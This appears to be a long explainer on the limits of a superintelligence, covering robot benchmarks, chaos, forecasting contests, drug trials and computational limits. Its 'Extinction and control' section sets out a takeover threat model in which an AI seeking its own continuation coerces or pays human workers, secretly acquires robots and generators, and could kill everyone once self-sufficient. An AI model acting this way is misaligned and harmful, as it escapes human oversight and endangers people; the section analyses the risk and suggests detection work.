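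Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rest, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time. She also thinks a very capable AI might design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology instead of using ordinary robots. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades, and physical limits on how fast anything can be built might also slow it down.

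### What could robots do in late 2026?

The best evidence on how well AI can control robots comes from a benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in November. In it, language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models write code to direct the robot while a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model gets five practice runs per task and is then tested in unfamiliar rooms.

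OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first among nine models, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. It did best at steering through a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt. If it succeeded every time at these four tasks, it completed only about a third of its attempts at the other six. No model got anything into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models placed five dishes in total. The models consistently had trouble with grasping. Whenever one put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without gripping it with its fingers.

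These failures could be due to the model or the robot's body. Having a person operate the same simulated robot by remote control would help distinguish the two, because if the person could load the washing machine, the robot's hands would be good enough. The software connecting the model to the robot also matters. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which robot arms controlled by Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With better control software and the same model, the success rate rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of the AI fell from about $164 to $13 per attempt.

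Robots do better at a single task they have trained for. Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate in a pilot project that put a humanoid running the company's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) explains that the robot took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car required. If the figure is a rate per part, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would make about 40 mistakes, and a person or another machine would have to correct the ones it did not notice.

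DeepMind's July results for the previous model show how much dexterity varies between similar tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. A self-sufficient AI would have to repair power stations, which is much harder than changing a bulb.

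General language models are nevertheless improving at robotics faster than many specialists expected. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that led the humanoid benchmark, painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and slicing cucumbers. But it has to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work. Some researchers think such models could completely replace specialised robot models, while others expect robots to still need a small, fast model on board. Anthropic has found that current frontier models cannot control humanoids without a pretrained controller, although newer models have made real gains.

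Rankings can exaggerate this progress. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that it led because it excelled at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, though it struggled with precise movements. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. Real buildings also contain unexpected conditions that no benchmark includes. One company's robot could walk on almost every surface, but not on an unusually rough carpet.

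Wang Xingxing, the head of the robot maker Unitree, said in August that a breakthrough in robot intelligence could take a decade. After GPT-6 Astra appeared, he cut that to one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026). Wang sells robots, so he has a reason to be optimistic. His standard for the breakthrough is also lower than Cotra's. It requires robots to complete 80% of their tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. A robot that failed one task in five would be useful in many homes but would still need people to handle its failures.

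### Extinction and control

An AI that aimed to keep running would need some people alive until it was self-sufficient, because without them its power supply and hardware would eventually fail. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a precondition for the scenario in which AI deliberately wipes out humanity. But an AI might still kill everyone earlier if it had a goal it could achieve before the electricity ran out, or if it wrongly concluded that its robots were ready to replace human workers.

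An AI could control people while still depending on their work, as human rulers have always depended on farmers, soldiers and clerks. It could do this if it were able to pay, persuade or threaten them. Payment might be enough for most, since people often work for large companies without knowing who makes the decisions. In the debate with Lee, Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes that people would not put up with it.

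Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers the AI would need. Cotra thinks a thousand or so people, alongside millions of robots, could plausibly be enough eventually. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because many small jobs in many places still need a person. Cotra also guesses that the AI would need tens of millions of people today.

The number of human workers an AI needs affects how it could take control and how people could resist. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep something like a normal economy going, and a large strike could shut it down. If it needed only a few hundred, it could manage with a small group of volunteers or prisoners, and everyone else could no longer stop it by refusing to work. Even a large workforce could stop it this way only if the workers knew what they were supporting and could act together,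 and a quartz miner may not know whose chips the quartz will end up in.

Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, estimate how many people it could lose without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes. She also suggests that, in the near term, investigators could look for signs that an AI is reducing its dependence on people, such as robots or generators that nobody can account for. An AI that tried to take over while it still depended on people would have a strong reason to do this, perhaps in secret and with human help.

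## Why would a superintelligence not know everything?

Even an AI that no longer needed human workers would not know many things, because knowledge depends on evidence as well as intelligence. Some facts leave no trace, and no instrument measures anything exactly. In some systems, tiny measurement errors soon ruin any prediction, and for some types of logical question, no single method can answer every case. People face the same limits, and the closer people already are to them, the less room a superintelligence would have to do better.

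### Missing evidence

Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, but only seven survive complete. A superintelligence could study them, together with fragments of the others, and write a convincing replacement for a lost play. But many different texts would fit the fragments equally well, so it couldn't tell which one Athenian audiences heard without new evidence, such as a papyrus copy that nobody has read yet.

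Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely advanced model can't extract more than the data contain. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who says that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts, which takes "contact with reality".

However, people often fail to use evidence they already have. Biologists had collected the sequences of millions of proteins years before AlphaFold predicted accurate shapes for many of them. Much of the necessary data was available, but nobody had a good enough way to analyse it. It is hard to tell which unanswered questions need more data and which need only better reasoning.

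### Questions that no procedure can settle

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can examine every possible program and always determine correctly which of the two it will do. This is the *halting problem*, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that such a checking program exists.
2. Write a second program that takes any program's code, asks the checker whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. It runs forever if the checker answers "stops", and stops if the checker answers "runs forever".
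3. Give the second program its own code. Whichever answer the checker gives about it is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

A superintelligence running on a computer is itself a program, so this limit applies to it.

In its modern form, Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem covers any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For every such set, there are statements about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from it. A superintelligence could add axioms to settle one of these statements, but the larger set would leave others open.

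Neither theorem gives people an advantage, since nobody has shown that humans can do what these proofs rule out for machines. The theorems still allow many individual questions to be answered. Anyone can see that a program consisting only of "go back to the start" never stops, and a superintelligence could settle many cases that defeat people. An engineer who needs to be sure that a program will stop can also write it in a form that makes this easy to prove.

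### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different results. Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts using a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The table is flat and frictionless, so simple geometry determines the ball's path.

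Suppose each disk has radius R, the gap between disks is at least L, and two possible paths of the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart.

1. The two paths meet the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. The difference is an angle of at least d ÷ R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so after the bounce the directions of the two paths differ by twice as much, or at least 2d ÷ R.
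3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2L ÷ R × d apart.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10^−10 m, it reaches 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if two paths started an atom's width apart and one led to the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it.

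When errors grow exponentially, even much better measurement extends a prediction only slightly. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can no longer predict its position by the fourth bounce. Making the placement a million times more precise, to within the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine bounces. More intelligence would not help, because the rules governing the ball's motion are already known and easy to apply.

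An atom's width is a more realistic practical limit on measuring the ball's position than Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because the ball and the disks consist of atoms that are always moving. Heninger treats this width as the best precision physically possible and cites the uncertainty principle, under which fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But for an object as heavy as a pinball, this trade-off matters only at much smaller distances. The principle alone would allow predictions of about 22 bounces for an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second. The exact limit matters little, since even a ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only about ten bounces.

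The atmosphere is also chaotic, and Hindustan Times reports that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) notes that, for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. A superintelligence with better instruments could probably forecast the weather further ahead than people can, but not years ahead.

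### Steering around what nobody can predict

Some people are much better at pinball than others, although nobody can predict a long series of bounces. As AI Impacts explains, professionals succeed by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

An agent can sometimes make a chaotic system predictable. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough can hold it upright. An agent can also prepare for every likely outcome. A city can't know which day its river will flood next year, but a high enough wall will protect it whenever the flood comes.

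These methods are the main reply to the argument that chaos would stop a superintelligence from outwitting humanity. If chaos made long-term plans impossible, people couldn't carry them out either, yet they build dams and run companies for decades. So chaos would keep an AI close to the human level only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and continuing scientific progress suggests that they haven't. The argument also requires that every route to the AI's goal depend on something unpredictable.

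Steering also has limits, because it requires the power to act on a system or to choose a different one, and it doesn't help when the task is the forecast itself. It can also be expensive, because a city that can't predict its next flood has to pay for a wall now, even if the flood is ten years away and construction could wait.

People can also be unpredictable on purpose. In rock paper scissors, a person who chooses each move by secretly rolling a die will win as often as they lose, on average, against any opponent. A superintelligence that couldn't see the die or influence the roll would do no better against them than a child. Guards who choose their patrol routes by lottery use the same method, although an intruder might find a way in that no patrol covers.

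### Imperfect estimates that people still can't improve

A superintelligence could be uncertain about something without making mistakes that humans could correct. Arbital uses the term *epistemic efficiency* for estimates that no human or human group can predictably improve on. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, which even a superintelligence may be unable to estimate exactly. But a person shouldn't be able to say that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the superintelligence would know that too.

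The number is roughly 9 × 10^56, so an estimate that was 1% off would be wrong by about 10^55 atoms. The estimate would still be epistemically efficient as long as nobody could tell in advance whether it was too high or too low.

Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to the stock market. Microsoft's share price is often wrong in hindsight, but someone without private information can't reliably predict that it will rise 20% in the next six months. He considers it at least as implausible that people would know better than a superintelligence. Private information is an exception here too. If you hide a coin in one hand, you know where it is and the AI may not, but only because you have seen something it hasn't.

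Epistemic efficiency is judged relative to people, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A superintelligence's forecast of next year's weather could be almost worthless and still be efficient, because nobody else could do better.

### How far above people could forecasting go?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have little advantage over people in some important fields. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that many tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning prediction error that no forecaster could remove with the information available. They think trained people are already "essentially near that limit" in these fields. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

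The AI researcher François Chollet, also quoted by Noahpinion, makes the broader conjecture that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. He accepts that smart individuals haven't quite reached the optimum.

A common way to measure forecasts is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average score has two parts:

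Average squared error = (forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

Suppose an event has a 70% chance given all the available information. A forecaster who says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, all of it irreducible. One who says 60% has an average squared error of 0.22, which looks almost as good. When irreducible error is high, forecasters who differ in skill can therefore get similar scores.

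The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. Suppose half of these events really have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. Someone who can tell which are which has an average error of only 0.17. Forecasters could therefore be close to the limit set by the newspapers they read but far from the limit set by everything written down somewhere. According to Hindustan Times, the British start-up Mantic already supplies its AI with specialist data from behind paywalls.

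Past opinions about what is predictable are also a reason for caution. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who in 2009 described long-term political forecasting as "simply impossible". Their evidence was a study by Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also asked how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century, given how different it would have been if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived female.

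Tetlock then ran a large forecasting contest, the Good Judgment Project, and found unusually skilled forecasters, known as *superforecasters*. In its first year, they had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were at 60 days. The questions covered months instead of decades, so the results don't refute Kahneman and Klein. But they show that ordinary forecasters were further from the limit than anyone could tell from those forecasters' results alone.

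### AI against superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench continually tests how well AI systems forecast future events. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where many people bet or vote on what will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. The same figure was 14% to 16% for the xAI and DeepMind systems. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions,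 which often require judgment about one-off events.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the market questions in more detail. The table uses August figures and the benchmark's 100-point scale, on which perfect foresight scores 100. The last column shows how much lower each forecaster's average squared error was than that of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions | Edge over the market (95% interval) |
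|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403) |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354) |
| Anyone who copied the price in the question | 70.9 | |
| Typical test model that saw the price | 68.1 | |
| Typical test model that didn't see the price | 51.5 | |
| Anyone who always answered 50% | 50 | |

Cassi's lead of one point is much too small to show that its system is better, because the two intervals overlap almost completely.

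Every entrant, including the superforecasters, saw a market price, so most of a good score can come from copying it. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of so many entries would beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters passed the uncorrected test. This is some evidence that their advantage is real, since other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

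The test's standard was the price on the due date, which was slightly unfair to the entrants because that price was ten days newer than the one in the question. But 75% of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than the older price, which they could have copied from the question.

### A human score from 2024

In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that the human score comes from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters in that round also worked mostly alone, although experiments show that teams do better, and they hardly updated their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

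The human result is also based on few questions. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters took part, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' score as 80.3 in April, against 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August it had fallen to 75.6 without any new forecasts, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder.

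Comparing forecasters with the market at the time they made their forecasts avoids this problem with the scale. But it assumes that beating the market was equally difficult in 2024 and 2026. If traders now use good AI forecasters, the same margin over the market is harder to achieve, and Cassi's result is more impressive than it looks.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems mostly follow the market. It points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, and that in a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, an AI matched the market but didn't beat it. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did beat the market. For example, they put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, when market prices implied just over 90%. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year,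 so the sample is small.

### AI against people forecasting at the same time

The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more recent comparison. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the ten AI bots that did best on other questions. Metaculus says the professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. This comparison avoids both problems Good Judgment complained about, an old baseline and people working alone.

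For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). The score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
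| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that, when the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. By summer 2026 this difference had almost disappeared. The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval in the table is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The bots could therefore have been anywhere from six points better than the professionals to nearly seven points worse.

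The best individual professionals may still be ahead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In summer, four did.

AI also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026, AIs took first, second and fifth place, and people took third and fourth. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

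Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. If all good forecasters were close to the limit of accuracy, extra money would improve accuracy little, and results like this would be common. But this win could also be due to luck, or to all the competitors being able to build on similar language models.

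### Why parity doesn't reveal the ceiling

AI should stop improving at about the human level if people are already close to the limit, and keep improving past that level if the limit is much higher. Both theories predict a period when AI and people are about equally accurate, so the 2026 results can't distinguish between them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but it couldn't have failed until very recently.

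A small lead is also hard to detect. The spring contest had 99 shared questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions, if they were equally variable. The bots' change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is therefore no evidence of either a plateau or further progress.

Several results would be more informative:

- **A lasting AI lead.** If bots beat fresh professional teams for several seasons, with intervals entirely above zero, people were not at the limit. A large lead on elections and other political questions would refute Narayanan and Kapoor.
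- **A long plateau.** If newer models kept improving at other tasks and had access to more information, but stopped getting better at forecasting, a low ceiling would be the likely explanation.
- **A better combination.** If the average of human and AI forecasts reliably beat both, then neither had reached the limit, because there was still error to remove.

There are signs that some AI forecasters have room to improve. Metaculus tested two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more did better every time. But these simple bots trailed professional forecasters, so the result doesn't show that extra reasoning helps beyond the human level. Telling the Future adds that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can, which should be fairly easy to fix.

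Trading profits are weaker evidence. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If skill explains this, market prices contain errors that a forecaster can correct. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful of many traders are likely to be lucky as well as skilled. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports a founder's claim that his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and accepts that this could be luck.

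People and AI could also be equally accurate because they make the same mistakes. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen, and these misses may all come from one large error about the same trend. But if forecasters keep missing in the same direction, someone who notices can correct their estimates, so the estimates are not epistemically efficient.

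### Forecasts that nobody has tested well

The limit may also differ for other kinds of forecast. A decision-maker often wants a *conditional* forecast, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

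Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal cause and effect. A bad economy could help the opposition win an election and then continue after the opposition takes office. A forecaster who knew this would correctly expect a bad economy if the opposition won, even if its policies were harmless. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times, which shows what the change causes and how much results vary by chance.

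In a game like this, researchers can estimate the true chance of each outcome and so calculate how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible. They can't do the same for a real election, because nobody can replay it. Forecasts over decades are even harder to study, because researchers would have to wait decades to learn the outcomes.

### Does intelligence have an optimum?

The forecasting results don't test Chollet's view very well. His view concerns how efficiently a mind turns information into useful conclusions, whereas much of AI's advantage in forecasting comes from using more information. According to Telling the Future, research that would take its writer a week can take an AI half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

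Chollet expects machines to have advantages such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but notes that people can get most of these from tools. However, a person with a search engine still has to read one page at a time. To test his view directly, researchers would have to give people and AI the same evidence and the same amount of thinking, but "the same amount" is hard to define for a brain and a computer.

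Superintelligence is defined only by performance, so even if Chollet were right that intelligence has an optimum, an AI could qualify by reading and calculating far more than any person could. The optimum would only prevent it from getting further ahead by becoming more intelligent beyond that point.

Smith suggests that the room for improvement depends on the task. He expects AI to become better than Terence Tao at mathematics, but thinks it may never be much better than the most thoughtful people at choosing where to have lunch. The AI mathematics results of 2026 support his expectation about mathematics. His claim about lunch is harder to test, partly because people disagree about which choice is best.

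Small improvements to near-optimal performance can still matter a lot in long projects, because small chances of failure add up. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 37% of the time, while an AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time.

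## Why would a superintelligence not be able to do everything?

Knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it. A superintelligence could work out exactly how to move a mountain and still lack the energy, time or machinery. *From AGI to ASI* lists "fundamental limitations" that would apply to any superintelligence. They include limits from logic, such as the halting problem, and five other kinds:

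| Source of the limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals, the energy that computing needs, and the information that fits in a given space | A radio message takes at least three minutes to reach Mars |
| Real time | How soon an experiment gives a result | A drug trial that treats patients for a year takes at least a year |
| Manipulating matter | Which objects can exist, and how fast anyone can build them | Concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength |
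| Observation and control | How precisely an agent can measure and steer things | Nobody can set next month's weather |
| Complexity | How many steps a computation needs | A large school has more possible timetables than any computer can check |

Some of these limits are absolute. Others are costs, which a capable enough agent could pay or find a way around.

### How much energy does a computation need?

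Landauer's principle sets a minimum for the energy needed to erase information. Erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is tiny, but some computations would need so many erasures that nobody could power them. One such computation is testing every possible 256-bit key to read an encrypted message, even if the AI erased only one bit for each key.

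1. There are 2^256 keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77.
2. At 2.9 × 10^−21 joules each, testing them all takes about 3 × 10^56 joules.
3. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for more than 10^22 years. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

The AI might find the right key early, but on average it would have to test half the keys. Running the computer at 3 kelvins instead of 300 would cut the energy needed to a hundredth, which is still far too much.

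The result depends heavily on key length. For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 10^18 joules, or roughly three days of the world's electricity use. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum, so such a search is impractical today, but Landauer's principle alone doesn't rule it out.

The calculation also applies only to brute force (trying every key) on a computer that erases information as it works. A *reversible* computer, which erases nothing, could in principle avoid the minimum energy. A large quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about 2^128 steps to search 2^256 keys. The AI might also find a flaw in the cipher that rules out most keys, or it could bribe someone who has the key.

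Today's computers are far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. An AI chip uses roughly 10^−12 joules for one arithmetic operation, which is hundreds of millions of times the minimum energy for one bit. Each operation handles many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but it still leaves a lot of room for better hardware.

The speed of light limits a fast mind more than a slow one. A message takes about three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars when the planets are closest. In that time, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could do about 50 hours' worth of human thinking. An AI spread across both planets would therefore have to let each part make most of its own decisions.

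### Building and controlling things

A superintelligence could not build everything that can be described, because some objects can't exist. A solid ball of gold as wide as Jupiter's orbit, for example, would collapse into a black hole. *From AGI to ASI* adds that even possible objects take time, energy and materials to build. Better designs reduce the amounts needed, but rarely to zero.

An agent also needs enough separate ways to act on whatever it wants to control. Suppose a building has one heater that warms two identical rooms equally. Even a superintelligence couldn't keep one room at 18 degrees and the other at 22 without a second heater or a valve. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors also limit how far ahead anyone can control what happens.

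### Delays that thinking can't remove

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggests asking how much a task gains from extra intelligence. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. In the same way, extra intelligence adds little once something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five things that could be:

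- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.
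- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing needs a minimum of energy.

Amodei uses this list to reject two extreme views. One is that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world within days. The other is that these obstacles would leave it with almost nothing to add.

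Rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to discover, illustrates the first and fourth items. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to choose the drug's target, TNIK, a protein that nobody had previously linked to fibrosis. The company dosed the first patient in its Phase III trial in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects final approval three to four years after Phase III began, "under favorable conditions".

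According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, researchers aim to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a Phase III trial of a drug discovered by AI. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, while doctors measure how quickly the amount of air they can breathe out declines. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. The result is promising, but that trial lasted only 12 weeks, too short to show whether the benefit lasts a year.

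Treatment takes 52 weeks of the three to four years. Recruiting patients, analysing results and getting approval take the other two or three years, and AI could speed up much of that work. If all of it went ten times faster, the whole process would take about 1.2 to 1.3 years. Making it instantaneous would save only another 10 to 16 weeks, because the treatment would still take a year.

Running many trials at once would help if enough patients were available, but a thousand trials of this size would need 320,000 people with the same uncommon disease. Running experiments at the same time is also impossible when each depends on the results of the one before. A series of five such experiments, each lasting a year, would take at least five years.

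### How far could simulation shorten the wait?

An AI that could simulate patients accurately enough wouldn't need to wait for results from real ones. The most direct method would be to calculate how every atom in the body moves. Such calculations usually advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^−15 seconds), so simulating one second takes 5 × 10^14 steps. A computer that performed a million steps a second would need about 16 years to do this, and the rentosertib trial lasts more than 31 million seconds.

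Simulating physics exactly is even more demanding. Describing 300 quantum particles that can each be in two states takes up to 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could avoid storing all these numbers, but a human body has far more than 300 particles.

These figures don't rule out useful simulations, because a good model can leave out most of the detail. AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein without following every movement of its atoms. A superintelligence might find a few hundred quantities that predict how a lung will respond to a drug. It would still have to check the model, and existing records might not be enough to do that for a new kind of drug.

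A trial of another drug for the same disease shows how hard the response is to predict. BioSpace's *BMS’ Phase 3 win for lung drug clouded by high-dose miss* reports that Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant improved lung capacity significantly more than a placebo at a dose of 60 milligrams, but not at 120 milligrams. The company presumably thought both doses had a good chance of success, since it tested both for a year. The higher dose may be less effective, or it may have missed the statistical threshold by chance. A simulation would have to get such details right before doctors could safely rely on it instead of a trial.

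AI could also shorten trials by finding an early sign of the final result, such as a substance in the blood that changes within 12 weeks. Researchers would first need data from patients followed for the full year to show that the sign was reliable, but later trials of similar drugs could then be much shorter. Amodei expects this kind of progress. He argues that other factors will at first limit what intelligence can achieve, but that AI will increasingly find ways around them, for example by learning from cells in a dish what once required live animals.

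Some past delays were also due to a lack of ideas. Amodei notes that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. A superintelligence could remove most of a delay like this one, but it could barely shorten a 52-week treatment period.

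### Which limits on computation has anyone proved?

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a computation needs grows with the size of the problem. One of its standard problems, *3-SAT*, is to find out whether n statements can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition involves at most three statements, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one combination of true and false values is quick, but there are 2^n combinations.

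The most famous open question in the field, *P versus NP*, is in effect whether some method can solve every 3-SAT problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Most experts assume no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It holds that there is some constant ε above zero for which no method can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(εn) steps. Researchers based hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems on it. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms need at most

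2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)) steps, for some constant C.

The coefficient of n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive ε. The algorithms' running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n, and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this leaves P versus NP open.

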